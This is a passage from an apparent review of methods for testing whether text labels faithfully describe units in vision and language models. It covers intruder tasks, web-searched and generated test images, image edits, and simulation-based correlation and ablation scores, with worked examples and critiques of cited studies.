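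A better labelling program could fix a low score if the unit is predictable. Otherwise, no short label will be faithful, and researchers need a different unit. Chiaburu and colleagues found that a score based on written labels for vision autoencoders didn't correlate with established measures that use no labels. Some of those measures, such as reconstruction error, were never meant to capture what a person can understand, so their lack of correlation is unsurprising. But one of them measures whether a unit responds to a single concept, and it didn't correlate either.

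*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) is the clearest attempt to measure a unit's interpretability separately from any label. Paulo and Belrose object that a score based on a label depends on choices such as how many examples the labelling program sees and how its instructions are worded. They also reject the assumption that a unit is interpretable only if a short text can capture it. They consider a unit interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't.

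Paulo and Belrose's task uses sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. The judge sees five short extracts of text, four that activate a unit and one intruder that doesn't, with some words highlighted in each. The judge has to find the intruder, and a guess is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose chose the four activating extracts differently from most of the picture experiments. They divided each unit's activations into ten bands, from weakest to strongest, and took all four extracts from one randomly chosen band.

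People found the intruder 64% of the time, averaged over 105 units, and 78% in the highest bands. A third of the units scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Accuracy was lowest for the weakest activations but still well above chance, and there it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable units. At least some units in a language model therefore have a recognisable pattern throughout their range. The judges were the two researchers, who knew the task far better than an ordinary rater would.

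This design covers the range, which top images can't do, but it rarely tested near misses, such as a perched bird for a unit that responds only to birds in flight, because the intruder activated other units and usually showed something unrelated. The four examples also always came from the same band, so a judge could succeed in every band even if the pattern changed from one band to the next.

Paulo and Belrose looked for such changes with a variant in which all five extracts activated the unit but one came from a different band. If a unit simply detected one thing, the odd extract should be impossible to find. The judge, a language model called Llama 3.1, reached 51% accuracy when four extracts came from the strongest band and one from the weakest. When most of the extracts came from a low band, its accuracy never rose above chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these units can't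 simply be detecting whether a single thing is present. Some of the difference between bands may be a matter of degree, as with a unit that responds more strongly to angrier sentences. But where the content itself changes, a label based on the strongest examples will give wrong predictions for the weaker ones, even if the unit has a clear pattern in both bands.

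## Labels checked on retrieved, generated and edited images

A label is a prediction about how a unit will respond to images that weren't used to write it. Researchers can test it by collecting such images and recording the unit's responses. Some take the images from an annotated dataset, while others search the web for the label or generate images from it. Nobody has to judge whether the label sounds right, so rater bias can't explain the result.

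### A butterfly unit that misses most butterflies

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues examined about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded each unit's activation for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

They first imitated Zhou and colleagues' rating study, in which workers named the theme of a unit's 60 top-activating images. They used the most common ImageNet class among the 60 images in place of a worker's answer. For unit 1199 in layer fc6, 59 of the 60 images show Monarch butterflies, so a rater who called it a Monarch unit would have described the images correctly.

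But the photographs include 1,241 Monarchs, and only 59 of them are among the unit's top 60 images. Monarchs appear throughout the unit's activation range, and 72 don't activate it at all. With the cutoff at the top 60 images, the label has 98% recall but only 5% precision.

A lower cutoff includes more Monarchs but also more other images. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues used a score called informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above the cutoff plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. Unit 1199 scored 0.82, and the best unit in the study, which also responded to Monarchs, scored 0.91. This means that at least 91% of Monarchs lie above the cutoff and at least 91% of other images lie below it. Nearly all the images above the cutoff still show something else, because only one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch, so a few per cent of the other photographs outnumber all the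 Monarchs. Gale and colleagues put the share showing something else at over 99%, although a score of 0.91 on these photographs implies about 98% at most.

Of the images that most strongly activated a third unit, number 255 in layer fc7, 97% were Monarchs. But at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. No other unit in the study did better on this measure.

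Gale and colleagues also tested three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but the units again had low hit rates and many false alarms. None of them met Zhou and colleagues' criterion that more than 75% of a unit's top 60 images fit the label.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their evidence is strong against labels such as "Monarch butterfly", but they compared the units only with object classes. Unit 1199 might respond reliably to a pattern of orange and black that many Monarchs share. If so, a faithful label exists but nobody has found it. They think the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

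### What people saw in synthetic images

In the same study, 333 paid volunteers looked at feature visualizations of 3,299 AlexNet units. An image generator produced 100 pictures for each unit, with settings that kept them fairly realistic. Five or six people saw each set and answered whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. They were trained to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture.

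| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreement on the name | Name matched the top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (hidden) | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% |
| fc6 (hidden) | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% |

The last two columns cover only the units for which at least 80% of people said yes. In the output layer, the names almost always matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most, so people could interpret this kind of picture. In the hidden layers, people usually agreed on a name, but it rarely matched the photograph's class.

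This is further evidence that agreement doesn't make a label faithful, but the figures for hidden units are rough because only about 11 units in conv5 qualified and a single photograph is a poor standard for judging what a unit does. For one conv5 unit, people wrote "dogs" and the top photograph showed a retriever, but a measure based on average activations selected the class "monitor".

The volunteers also rejected most of the hidden units. About four in five answers were "no", so they were not seeing familiar objects everywhere. The instructions encouraged this caution, but a task that supplies a label and asks whether it fits might not encourage it.

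### Searching the web for the label

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, tested labels on pictures from a web search. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and studied the 64 units in its last hidden layer. Their labelling method, concept induction, starts with photographs whose objects people have listed. For each unit, it separates the photographs that produce at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation from those that produce at most 20%. A logic program then searches about two million categories from Wikipedia for a label that is true of the first group and false of the second.

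The program ranks labels by coverage, the share of these photographs that a label sorts correctly. Each of the 50 units that ever activated received a label with coverage above 0.96. Coverage is the same measure as accuracy, so it has the same weakness when concepts are rare.

Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each unit's label as a hypothesis. They searched for it on Google Images and ran the first pictures through the network. They also recorded the unit's response to the pictures for all the other labels. A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its own pictures activated the unit, which happened for 20 of the 50 units.

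| Unit | Label | Pictures found with this label that activated the unit | Pictures found with other labels that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 1 | cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 22 | skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 43 | central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 | dishcloth, toaster | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| 60 | paper towels, jar | 0% | 1.2% |

The test was useful for rejecting bad labels. "Paper towels, jar" had coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 pictures found with that label activated the unit. "Dishcloth, toaster" also had coverage of 0.999, but the unit responded more often to pictures of other things.

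The rule for confirming a label is too lenient because it ignores how often the unit responds to other pictures, which is given in the last column. "Central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, counts as confirmed for a unit that also responds to 85% of the other pictures. The label then passed a significance test on pictures that Dalal and colleagues had held back, with a p-value below 0.00001. That test shows only that the unit responds more strongly to central reservations on average. Someone who saw the unit respond would still have little reason to expect a central reservation in the picture.

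The same pattern appears with a different network and set of photographs. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms labels for 32 of 64 units. Among these, the unit labeled "snowy_mountain" responds to 95% of the pictures found with that label and 53% of the others.

### What the crosswalk percentages mean

Dalal and colleagues write that a picture counted as activating a unit if it reached 80% of the unit's maximum activation. The crosswalk unit's maximum was 10.90, so its threshold would be 8.72. That threshold is inconsistent with their other figures. They report that 43 of 47 held-out crosswalk pictures reached it, which would make the average activation at least 7.98, but they give the average as 4.17.

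The real threshold was almost certainly zero. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists the same percentages for another unit, labelled "building", under activations above zero. Its crosswalk figures, 88.8% and 28.2%, are also nearly the same as the earlier ones. So the crosswalk unit responds at least slightly to 88.7% of crosswalk pictures and 28.9% of the others.

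How often an activating picture shows a crosswalk depends on how common crosswalks are, as well as on these two rates. Suppose crosswalks appear in 1% of 10,000 photographs. About 89 of the 100 crosswalk pictures would activate the unit, along with about 2,860 of the other 9,900, so only 3% of the activating pictures would show a crosswalk. Dalal and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, call this share precision, but in label scoring it is called recall.

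Counting only strong responses helps, but it also excludes many crosswalk pictures. When the threshold is 40% of the maximum, only 1.5% of the other pictures from the web pass it. Fewer than half of the held-back crosswalk pictures would pass, because their median activation was 4.13 and the threshold is 4.36. If half of all crosswalk pictures passed, about a quarter of the pictures above the threshold would show a crosswalk. In a set of scene photographs that Dalal and colleagues had workers annotate more fully, 9.8% of the pictures without crosswalks passed the same threshold, which would lower that share to about 5%.

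The 2024 paper proposes showing users such rates as "error margins", but misinterprets them. For a unit labelled "buffet", 12.4% of web pictures without a buffet exceed 20% of the maximum activation. Dalal and colleagues conclude that when the unit responds this strongly, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is a share of the pictures without buffets, not of the detections. If 1% of pictures show a buffet, more than 90% of the detections would be wrong. The margin also failed on the annotated photographs, where 25.8% of those without a buffet exceeded the same threshold.

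Web pictures are also poor at separating a label from a broader one. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the original study, tested labels from two other methods on the same units. CLIP-Dissect labelled the crosswalk unit "restaurants", which the test rejected because the unit responded to 32% of restaurant pictures and 34% of the others. The language model GPT-4, working from lists of the objects in the photographs, labelled it "Street Scene". The unit responded to 92.1% of the pictures for that label and 29.9% of the others, almost the same as for "cross_walk".

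A picture of a crosswalk is usually a street scene, so both labels predict that the unit will respond to it. Pictures of streets without crosswalks would show which label is better. Dalal and colleagues noticed that some of the non-crosswalk pictures that activated the unit showed other parts of roads. They suspected that these road features caused the activation, but their test did not include a set of pictures chosen to check this.

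### Images generated from the label

A search engine can only return existing pictures, and it may return few for an unusual label. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) instead generates images for the label with a text-to-image model.

Their program gives the label to the image model and generates a set of pictures, typically 50. It runs these through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and compares the activations in two ways. The first score is AUC, here the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph does. The second is the mean activation difference:

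(mean for generated pictures − mean for control photographs) / standard deviation for control photographs

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units from four classifiers, where the correct label is the name of the class. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and names chosen at random scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated pictures activated the units only slightly more than real photographs of the same class, so they seem to be a reasonable substitute for photographs of familiar objects. The check doesn't show that the scores can separate a correct label from a nearly correct one, because a random class name is usually far from correct.

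They then compared labelling programs on 50 hidden units from each of six networks. MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, close to chance. CLIP-Dissect's ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, and INVERT's from 0.73 to 0.96.

Some of MILAN's labels were "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which an image model can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues argue that the labels are partly at fault, since an explanation should be easy for people to understand. That criticism is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" could be a faithful label for a unit in an early layer, and a person could check it quickly. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the generator failed, and MILAN's scores probably reflect both.

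How the methods compare also depends on the score. INVERT selects labels by their AUC, so it has an advantage when AUC is also the test, as Kopf and colleagues point out. CLIP-Dissect did better in most of the networks on the mean activation difference. *LINE* creates a similar problem because it generates images of concepts as part of its labelling process. A program that tests its labels on generated images will tend to do well on a benchmark of generated images, whether or not its labels predict the unit's response to photographs.

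### Why labels that are too specific score well

Testing a label on generated images shows whether images that fit the label activate the unit, but not what else activates it. The test therefore favours narrow labels, as precision does.

This example reuses the two invented units from the discussion of recall. The bird unit has an activation of 10 for flying birds and 0 for perched ones, and half of the images the generator produces for "bird" show perched birds. The cat unit has an activation of 10 for black cats and 9 for other cats, and one in five images produced for "cat" shows a black cat.

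| Unit | Label | Fault | Average activation for generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying birds | bird in flight | none | 10 |
| Flying birds | bird | too generic | 5 |
| Cats | cat | none | 9.2 |
| Cats | black cat | too specific | 10 |

The control photographs are the same for every label, so ranking a unit's labels by mean activation difference gives the same order as ranking them by the last column. This order correctly puts "bird in flight" above "bird", but it also puts "black cat" above "cat". The two cat labels have nearly the same AUC, because images of both activate the unit more than almost every control photograph does.

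Adding detail to a label doesn't hurt its score on this test as long as the pictures still activate the unit. For example, "black cat asleep on a sofa" would score about as well as "black cat", even though it describes far fewer of the images the unit responds to. The score even rises if the extra detail happens to match what the unit responds to most strongly.

Asking raters about the top-activating images as well wouldn't reveal the problem with the label "black cat", because both tests concentrate on the images that activate the unit most. The missing evidence is the images of tabby cats that activate it less strongly.

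Generated pictures can also repeat the coincidence that made a wrong label plausible. The invented strap unit was labeled "dog" because the dogs in its top images wore collars. If the image model was trained on similar photographs, it may generate many dogs with collars, and those pictures will activate the unit. "Dog" would then score fairly well even though the unit is responding to the collars. Testing the unit on dogs without collars would avoid this, but a researcher would have to suspect the collars before running that test.

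In 2024, Shaham and colleagues used generated images to test labels from MAIA, their program that runs its own experiments on a unit, and from human experts who had studied some of the same units. MAIA's labels predicted strong activations about as well as the experts' labels and better than MILAN's. The experts could also run experiments, so the result doesn't show how well an ordinary rater's labels would do. The comparison also has the same bias towards narrow labels, which could have favoured MAIA's labels because they are often too specific.

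Running experiments on every unit is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* puts the cost of MAIA's labels at about $65 for 100 units of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. These figures include second attempts at about 10 and 20 units, respectively, for which the first run produced no label.

### Changing one part of an image

Two pictures from a search engine or an image model differ in many ways, so it can be hard to tell which difference changed the activation. Editing a single picture avoids this. For the strap unit, a researcher could remove only the collar from the photograph of the spaniel. If the activation drops to almost nothing, "dog" can't be the whole explanation. Adding the collar to a picture of a goat would then show whether the unit responds to it without a dog.

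An edit can also introduce something that the unit responds to. A plain square over the collar adds four sharp edges, and a generated patch of fur may differ from real fur in ways that affect the network, even if it looks natural to a person. Researchers can check for this by making a similar edit to a part of the picture that should not matter. A general label should be tested on several pictures, since one edit shows only what mattered in one photograph.

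A unit's response can depend on parts of an image outside the region where it activates. An activation map of Hernandez and colleagues' unit for grass near animals would highlight only the grass, but erasing the animals would still reduce the activation.

This is a particular concern for sparse autoencoders in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them in every layer. By the later layers, the numbers for one patch can depend on any part of the picture, so an autoencoder unit may respond at a patch of sky because there is an aeroplane elsewhere. A participant in Colin and colleagues' clicking task could therefore click on the right place and still be wrong about why the unit responded. To find the cause, a researcher would have to change the highlighted patch and the rest of the picture separately, then compare the effects on the unit's activation.

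Deleting a unit tests how much the network relies on it. According to Gale and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that removing the most selective units tended to harm a network's recognition of the matching objects more than its recognition of others. A unit like number 1199 may therefore help AlexNet recognise Monarchs even though most Monarch images don't activate it above a strict cutoff. Even then, "Monarch butterfly" would still be a poor prediction of when the unit activates.

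## Scoring labels by simulated activations

Images found or generated for a label show whether the unit responds to what the label describes, but they reveal much less about what else activates it. Simulation tests both. The researcher hides the unit's activations and has a simulator, which can be a person or a program, predict them from the label alone:

1. Choose images that nobody used to write the label.
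2. Give the simulator the label and one of these images.
3. Record the activation that the simulator predicts.
4. Repeat this for all the images.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The simulator does not rate the label and has no access to the real activations, so it can't adjust its predictions to make the label fit.

For example, with the invented unit that responds to buckled straps, the simulator's prediction is the probability that the label is true of the image.

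| Image | Real activation | Predicted from "dog" | Predicted from "buckled strap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel in a collar | 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Terrier in a collar | 9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Leather handbag | 8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Goat with a bell on a strap | 7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Retriever without a collar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The label "dog" fits the top two images perfectly. "Buckled strap" scores worse on them because fur hides part of each buckle, which reduces the simulator's confidence. A rater who saw only those two images would probably prefer "dog".

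To calculate the correlation, we multiply each activation's difference from the average activation, 6, by the matching prediction's difference from the average prediction, 0.5. For "dog", the six products are 2, 1.5, −1, −0.5, −2.5 and 2.5, which add up to 2. For "buckled strap", they add up to 7.1. Dividing each sum by the spread of the two lists gives a correlation of 0.18 for "dog" and 0.89 for "buckled strap". The predictions and activations can be on different scales because scale doesn't affect correlation.

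For a single-phrase label, this score is the correlation score from Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, with the simulator's predictions as the concept vector. It therefore depends on which images the researcher chooses and how well the simulator recognizes the concept in them.

### GPT-4 as explainer and simulator

The procedure comes from research on language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read the text excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and write an explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each word, or piece of a word, in other excerpts.

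OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, covers all 307,200 neurons in the model. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Its explanations scored higher when it generated possible counterexamples and revised an explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

Using one model in both roles creates a risk that an explanation predicts the neuron through wording that means something to GPT-4 but not to a person. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* calls this steganography. Bills and colleagues checked for it and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This makes steganography unlikely, but people might also prefer an explanation that is clear but wrong.

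In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test to 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on text that fits it and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fitted the explanation.

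Average precision was 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the sentences that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation. For example, a neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not to 2003. Huang and colleagues also replaced a neuron's activation with the value it took on a different input, and found no evidence that the labelled concept affected the model's output through that neuron.

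Among the 300 explanations, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1 on the stricter test. This shows that differences in simulation score above 0.8 were almost meaningless. It doesn't show that simulation fails to separate good explanations from terrible ones, because all 300 came from the top of the scale. The stricter test was also harsh in counting any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one.

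Huang and colleagues attribute the high simulation scores to top-and-random sampling, because the five top-activating and five random excerpts behind each score would rarely include a near miss.

### SigLIP as simulator

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted simulation to images. They wanted a simulator that could handle any phrase and image and make roughly the same predictions as a person. It also had to be a different model from the one that produced the labels, since two copies of a model would make the same mistakes.

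They chose SigLIP. To turn its similarity score for a text and an image into a probability that concept *c* is present in image *x*, they used

*P*(*c* | *x*) = σ(*a* × [similarity(*c*, *x*) + *b*])

where σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They fitted the constants *a* and *b* to ImageNet photographs, using both the class names and broader categories. They preferred SigLIP to CLIP because its training treats each match between a text and an image as a separate yes-or-no question. This suits photographs that show several things at once.

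The method takes little compute because SigLIP processes each image once, and each new label then only has to be compared with the stored results. Oikarinen and Weng could therefore test every label on 10,000 held-out ImageNet photographs, without favouring those that strongly activated the unit, whereas Bills and colleagues had used five to ten excerpts per neuron.

Labels from existing programs did badly. These are the average scores for the last group of convolutional layers in ResNet-50:

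| Labels | Correlation score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanations, from dataset labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanations, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 |

A correlation of 0.187 means that the predictions account for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Yet in Oikarinen and Weng's earlier study, people who rated CLIP-Dissect's labels against the top ten images gave them an average of 3.57 out of 5. The two results cover different sets of units, but we would expect both if the rating task left out most of the evidence. A label could then score well by describing the images that raters saw, even if it predicted little about the rest.

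Units also affect the network's predictions on images outside their top activations. Oikarinen and Weng removed each ResNet-50 unit in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most, the number MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of the total effect of removing it. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

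Ablation scoring uses this effect on the network. The researcher replaces the unit's activation with the simulated one, lets the network finish processing the image, and measures how far the loss moves from its original value. The score compares this with the error from a crude substitute, the unit's average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change in loss with simulated activations) / (change in loss with the average activation)

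Both changes are sums of absolute differences over all the test images. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average activation scores 0. The simulated activations must now be on the right scale, so the researchers first fit a multiplier and an offset on separate images. The best labels in the table remove only about 7% of the error left by using the average activation. The ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation score, so correlation, which takes less compute, is a good indication of which labels would score higher on both.

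Oikarinen and Weng say a low score may mean that the label is poor, that the unit has no simple explanation, or that the simulator is too weak. They think many units are simply hard to explain. Scores were even lower in earlier layers, and CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.067 in ResNet-50's first group of layers. This is partly because the simulator gives one number for a whole image, while an early unit may respond to a small patch of it.

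A simulator can also predict where in an image a unit will respond. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) used Grounded SAM 2, a program that outlines the part of an image matching a phrase. For the label "lamps", it predicted 1 for patches that contained a lamp and 0 for the others. The researchers then correlated these predictions with the unit's activations on the same patches. They did not use GPT-4o for this because it couldn't reliably locate objects in an image.

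### Why a weighted sum can fit better than a phrase

The linear explanations in the table describe a unit with several concepts and a weight for each. The simulated activation is

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁ × *P*(*c*₁ | *x*) + *w*₂ × *P*(*c*₂ | *x*) + …

This helps when a unit responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another. For example, unit 136 in the last group of layers in ResNet-50 activates most strongly for images of snow and skiing, and less strongly for dogs and similar animals. Other labelling programs described only the snow.

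An invented version with round numbers shows how much such a label can miss. Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, ten show snow and have an activation of 9, another 100 show dogs and have an activation of 3, and the remaining 890 have an activation of 0. With a perfect simulator, the correlations are:

| Label | Correlation |
|---|---|
| snow | 0.69 |
| dog | 0.70 |
| snow or dog | 0.89 |
| 3 × snow + 1 × dog | 1 |

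The label "snow" describes all ten top-activating images and "dog" describes none, but "dog" predicts the activations slightly better because far more images show dogs than snow. "Snow or dog" covers both groups but predicts the same activation for each. Only the weighted sum also predicts that the unit will respond three times as strongly to snow as to dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng find the weights by fitting the real activations on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A search then adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would raise the correlation on separate images by less than 0.02. The explanations for ResNet-50 contain four or five concepts on average, and those for one vision transformer contain fewer than two.

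A weighted sum of concepts is harder to assess than a phrase. For one ResNet-50 unit, CLIP-Dissect chose "lobster" and MILAN chose "human hands", while the linear explanation gave the largest weights to crustaceans and wind instruments. Few raters would find that combination convincing, even if it predicts the unit's activations better. It may also be more useful, because it shows that the unit responds to unrelated things.

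However, the comparison with single phrases isn't quite fair. The linear explanations contain more concepts, and the program chose those concepts to predict activations across the whole range, which is what the test measures. Testing on held-out images rules out simple memorisation but doesn't remove this advantage.

### Simulation and generated images rank programs differently

Two papers from 2026 use simulation alongside tests on generated images, and the two kinds of test favour different programs.

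*LINE* describes a program in which a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws it, and the unit's average activation on the pictures becomes the label's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose something better. Averaged over four convolutional networks, with 100 units from each, the results were:

| Program | AUC on generated images | Simulation correlation |
|---|---|---|
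| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect comes last on generated images but first, by a small margin, on simulation. These averages leave out two vision transformers where a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's labels. With those included, LINE has the best correlation, at 0.047, and Describe-and-Dissect is second, at 0.041.

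*LINE* attributes Describe-and-Dissect's poor result on generated images to broad labels such as "various perched creatures". This explanation is consistent with such tests' bias towards narrow labels. A broad label may still predict many of a unit's moderate activations on ordinary photographs.

The paper also presents its correlation scores as evidence that LINE's labels match the full range of activations. The scores do suggest that LINE's lead isn't just a product of testing with generated images, but a correlation of 0.047 is far too low to support the stronger claim. Absolute scores are hard to compare between papers, though, because small choices in the set-up evidently change them a lot. CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 average 0.033 in this study and 0.187 in Oikarinen and Weng's, although both use the same SigLIP model.

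Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, tried to remove misleading associations before choosing a label. For each top-activating image, their program finds a similar image that activates the unit less than average. It represents both as lists of numbers produced by CLIP and subtracts from the first what it shares with the second:

*v* = *φ*(*x*⁺) − *γ* × ⟨*φ*(*x*⁺), *φ*(*x*⁻)⟩ × *φ*(*x*⁻)

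Here *φ* is CLIP's representation, *x*⁺ is the activating image, *x*⁻ is the similar one, and *γ* sets how much to subtract. The program combines the results for 30 pairs and picks the label closest to the combined result.

This helped with one unit whose top images nearly all contained spiders. Other programs labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The similar images with low activations contained spiders and insects but no webs, so Contrastive Semantic Projection chose "spider web". Only the images generated for that label activated the unit strongly. But subtracting too much can make a label worse. The correct label "elephant" became "elephant tree", a plant, because the similar images showed other animals. Halving *γ* brought back an elephant label.

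Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units from each of two convolutional networks and two sparse autoencoders. The averages below come from the tests in which every program chose from the same list of labels:

| Program | Activation on generated images, as a share of the unit's maximum | Simulation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 41% | 0.242 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 0.237 |
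| Linear explanations | 37% | 0.276 |
| SemanticLens | 36% | 0.233 |

Each of the two leading programs wins on the test that most resembles its own method. Linear explanations are fitted to the whole activation range, and Bouanani and colleagues call them "naturally aligned" with the simulation score. Contrastive Semantic Projection works from the strongest activations, and the test on generated images gives higher scores to labels that produce strong activations.

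There is little direct evidence on whether simulation agrees with human raters in vision. In Bai and colleagues' study, people rated Describe-and-Dissect's labels higher than CLIP-Dissect's. This matches the order on simulation in *LINE*, but not the order on generated images. The comparison covers only two programs across separate studies, and the raters saw only top-activating images. Bouanani and colleagues had no human raters, and they warn that labels can score well on their measures and still be unintuitive.

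### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator may not recognise the concept in a label. Some of the linear explanations built from dataset labels used the word "leporid", a category that includes rabbits. Oikarinen and Weng think such words are very hard for the simulator to process, so a faithful label can get a low score when "rabbit" would not. A researcher can try a synonym, or test the simulator on images that people have already annotated. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced true class labels with a vision-language model's estimates, the correlation score became noticeably worse at matching units to their known labels, which gives an idea of how much such errors can affect the score.

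Specialised images make the problem worse. Bouanani and colleagues studied units in a model for skin lesions and used DermLIP, a vision-language model trained for dermatology, as the simulator. They had no suitable image generator for dermatology, so simulation was the only one of their tests they could run. The reliability of its scores is limited by DermLIP's accuracy on skin images.

A subtler error arises if the simulator makes the same associations as people. Models such as SigLIP learn from images paired with text, and the text for a picture of a web may well mention a spider even when none is visible. Suppose a unit responds to webs. Its activations are 10 and 9 for two webs with spiders, 8 and 7 for two empty webs, 1 for a spider on a leaf, and 1 for a beach with no spider. With a perfect simulator, the simulated activations for the label "spider" would have a correlation of 0.18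 with the real ones. If the simulator instead gives each empty web a 0.6 chance of showing a spider, the correlation rises to 0.48, although the label is no better.

This kind of error matters most for judging plausible labels, because it could raise a label's score for the same reason that people find the label convincing. Agreement between the simulator and human raters would then not be independent evidence. The calibration can't correct a confusion between spiders and webs, because *a* and *b* are the same for every concept. Researchers can check for this confusion with images that show only one of the two, such as empty webs and spiders on leaves. More generally, they can compare SigLIP's scores with crowd workers' answers about what each image shows.

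The simulator may also favour labels made with a related model. Oikarinen and Weng built their best linear explanations with one version of SigLIP and tested them with another, so they repeated the test with CLIP as the simulator. All the average scores for ResNet-50 fell, with the largest drop for the explanations built with SigLIP, from 0.377 to 0.296. Those built from dataset labels fell from 0.292 to 0.255, so the gap between the two shrank by about half. CLIP-Dissect's labels, which a CLIP model had helped to choose, lost the least in relative terms, falling from 0.187 to 0.173. The ranking stayed the same, so a shared model seems to explain only part of the advantage.

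*LINE* includes a similar check for image generators. Its program and the benchmark normally use the same generator. When the program used a different one, its scores on generated images fell but stayed above those of the other programs. The simulation scores hardly changed, as expected, since that test uses no generated images. Neither check would detect a mistake that all the models share. For example, CLIP and SigLIP were both trained on images paired with text, so both might wrongly detect a spider in a picture of an empty web.

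## Human annotation across the whole range of activations

A person can see that an empty web has no spider in it, so having people do the simulator's job is one way to avoid the mistakes that simulators share. *Beyond Top Activations* takes this approach. Its raters see a label and 15 photographs, and select the photographs that contain the labelled concept. They don't judge whether the label suits the unit. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the raters' selections and the unit's activations.

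In this task, a rater who found "dog" a perfectly convincing label for the invented strap unit would still select the retriever and leave out the handbag. Both answers would be correct, but they would lower the label's score.

Human annotation across the whole range of activations is expensive because three raters would need to look at all 50,000 images in a typical probing dataset, which costs about $600 for a single label. Raters also make mistakes, which badly distort the results when the concept is rare.

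### Choosing which images to show

When a concept is rare, a few images contribute nearly all of the correlation score. Suppose 50 of 50,000 photographs show the concept and the unit is active on exactly those 50. They contribute 99.9% of the correlation, but a random sample of 180 photographs has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing the informative images more often and then giving each one less weight. If random sampling would pick an image with probability *p* and the new procedure picks it with probability *q*, the researcher multiplies its contribution by *p*/*q*. An image that comes up 100 times as often as it should counts for a hundredth as much, so the average stays right. The estimate varies least from sample to sample when *q* is proportional to the size of the image's contribution:

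*q*(*x*) ∝ |*ā*(*x*) × *c̄*(*x*)|

Here *ā* and *c̄* are the activation and the concept entry in standard deviations from their averages, so their product is the image's contribution. The catch is that nobody knows *c̄* before the raters have done their work. The researchers use SigLIP's guess instead, and take a fifth of the draws purely at random:

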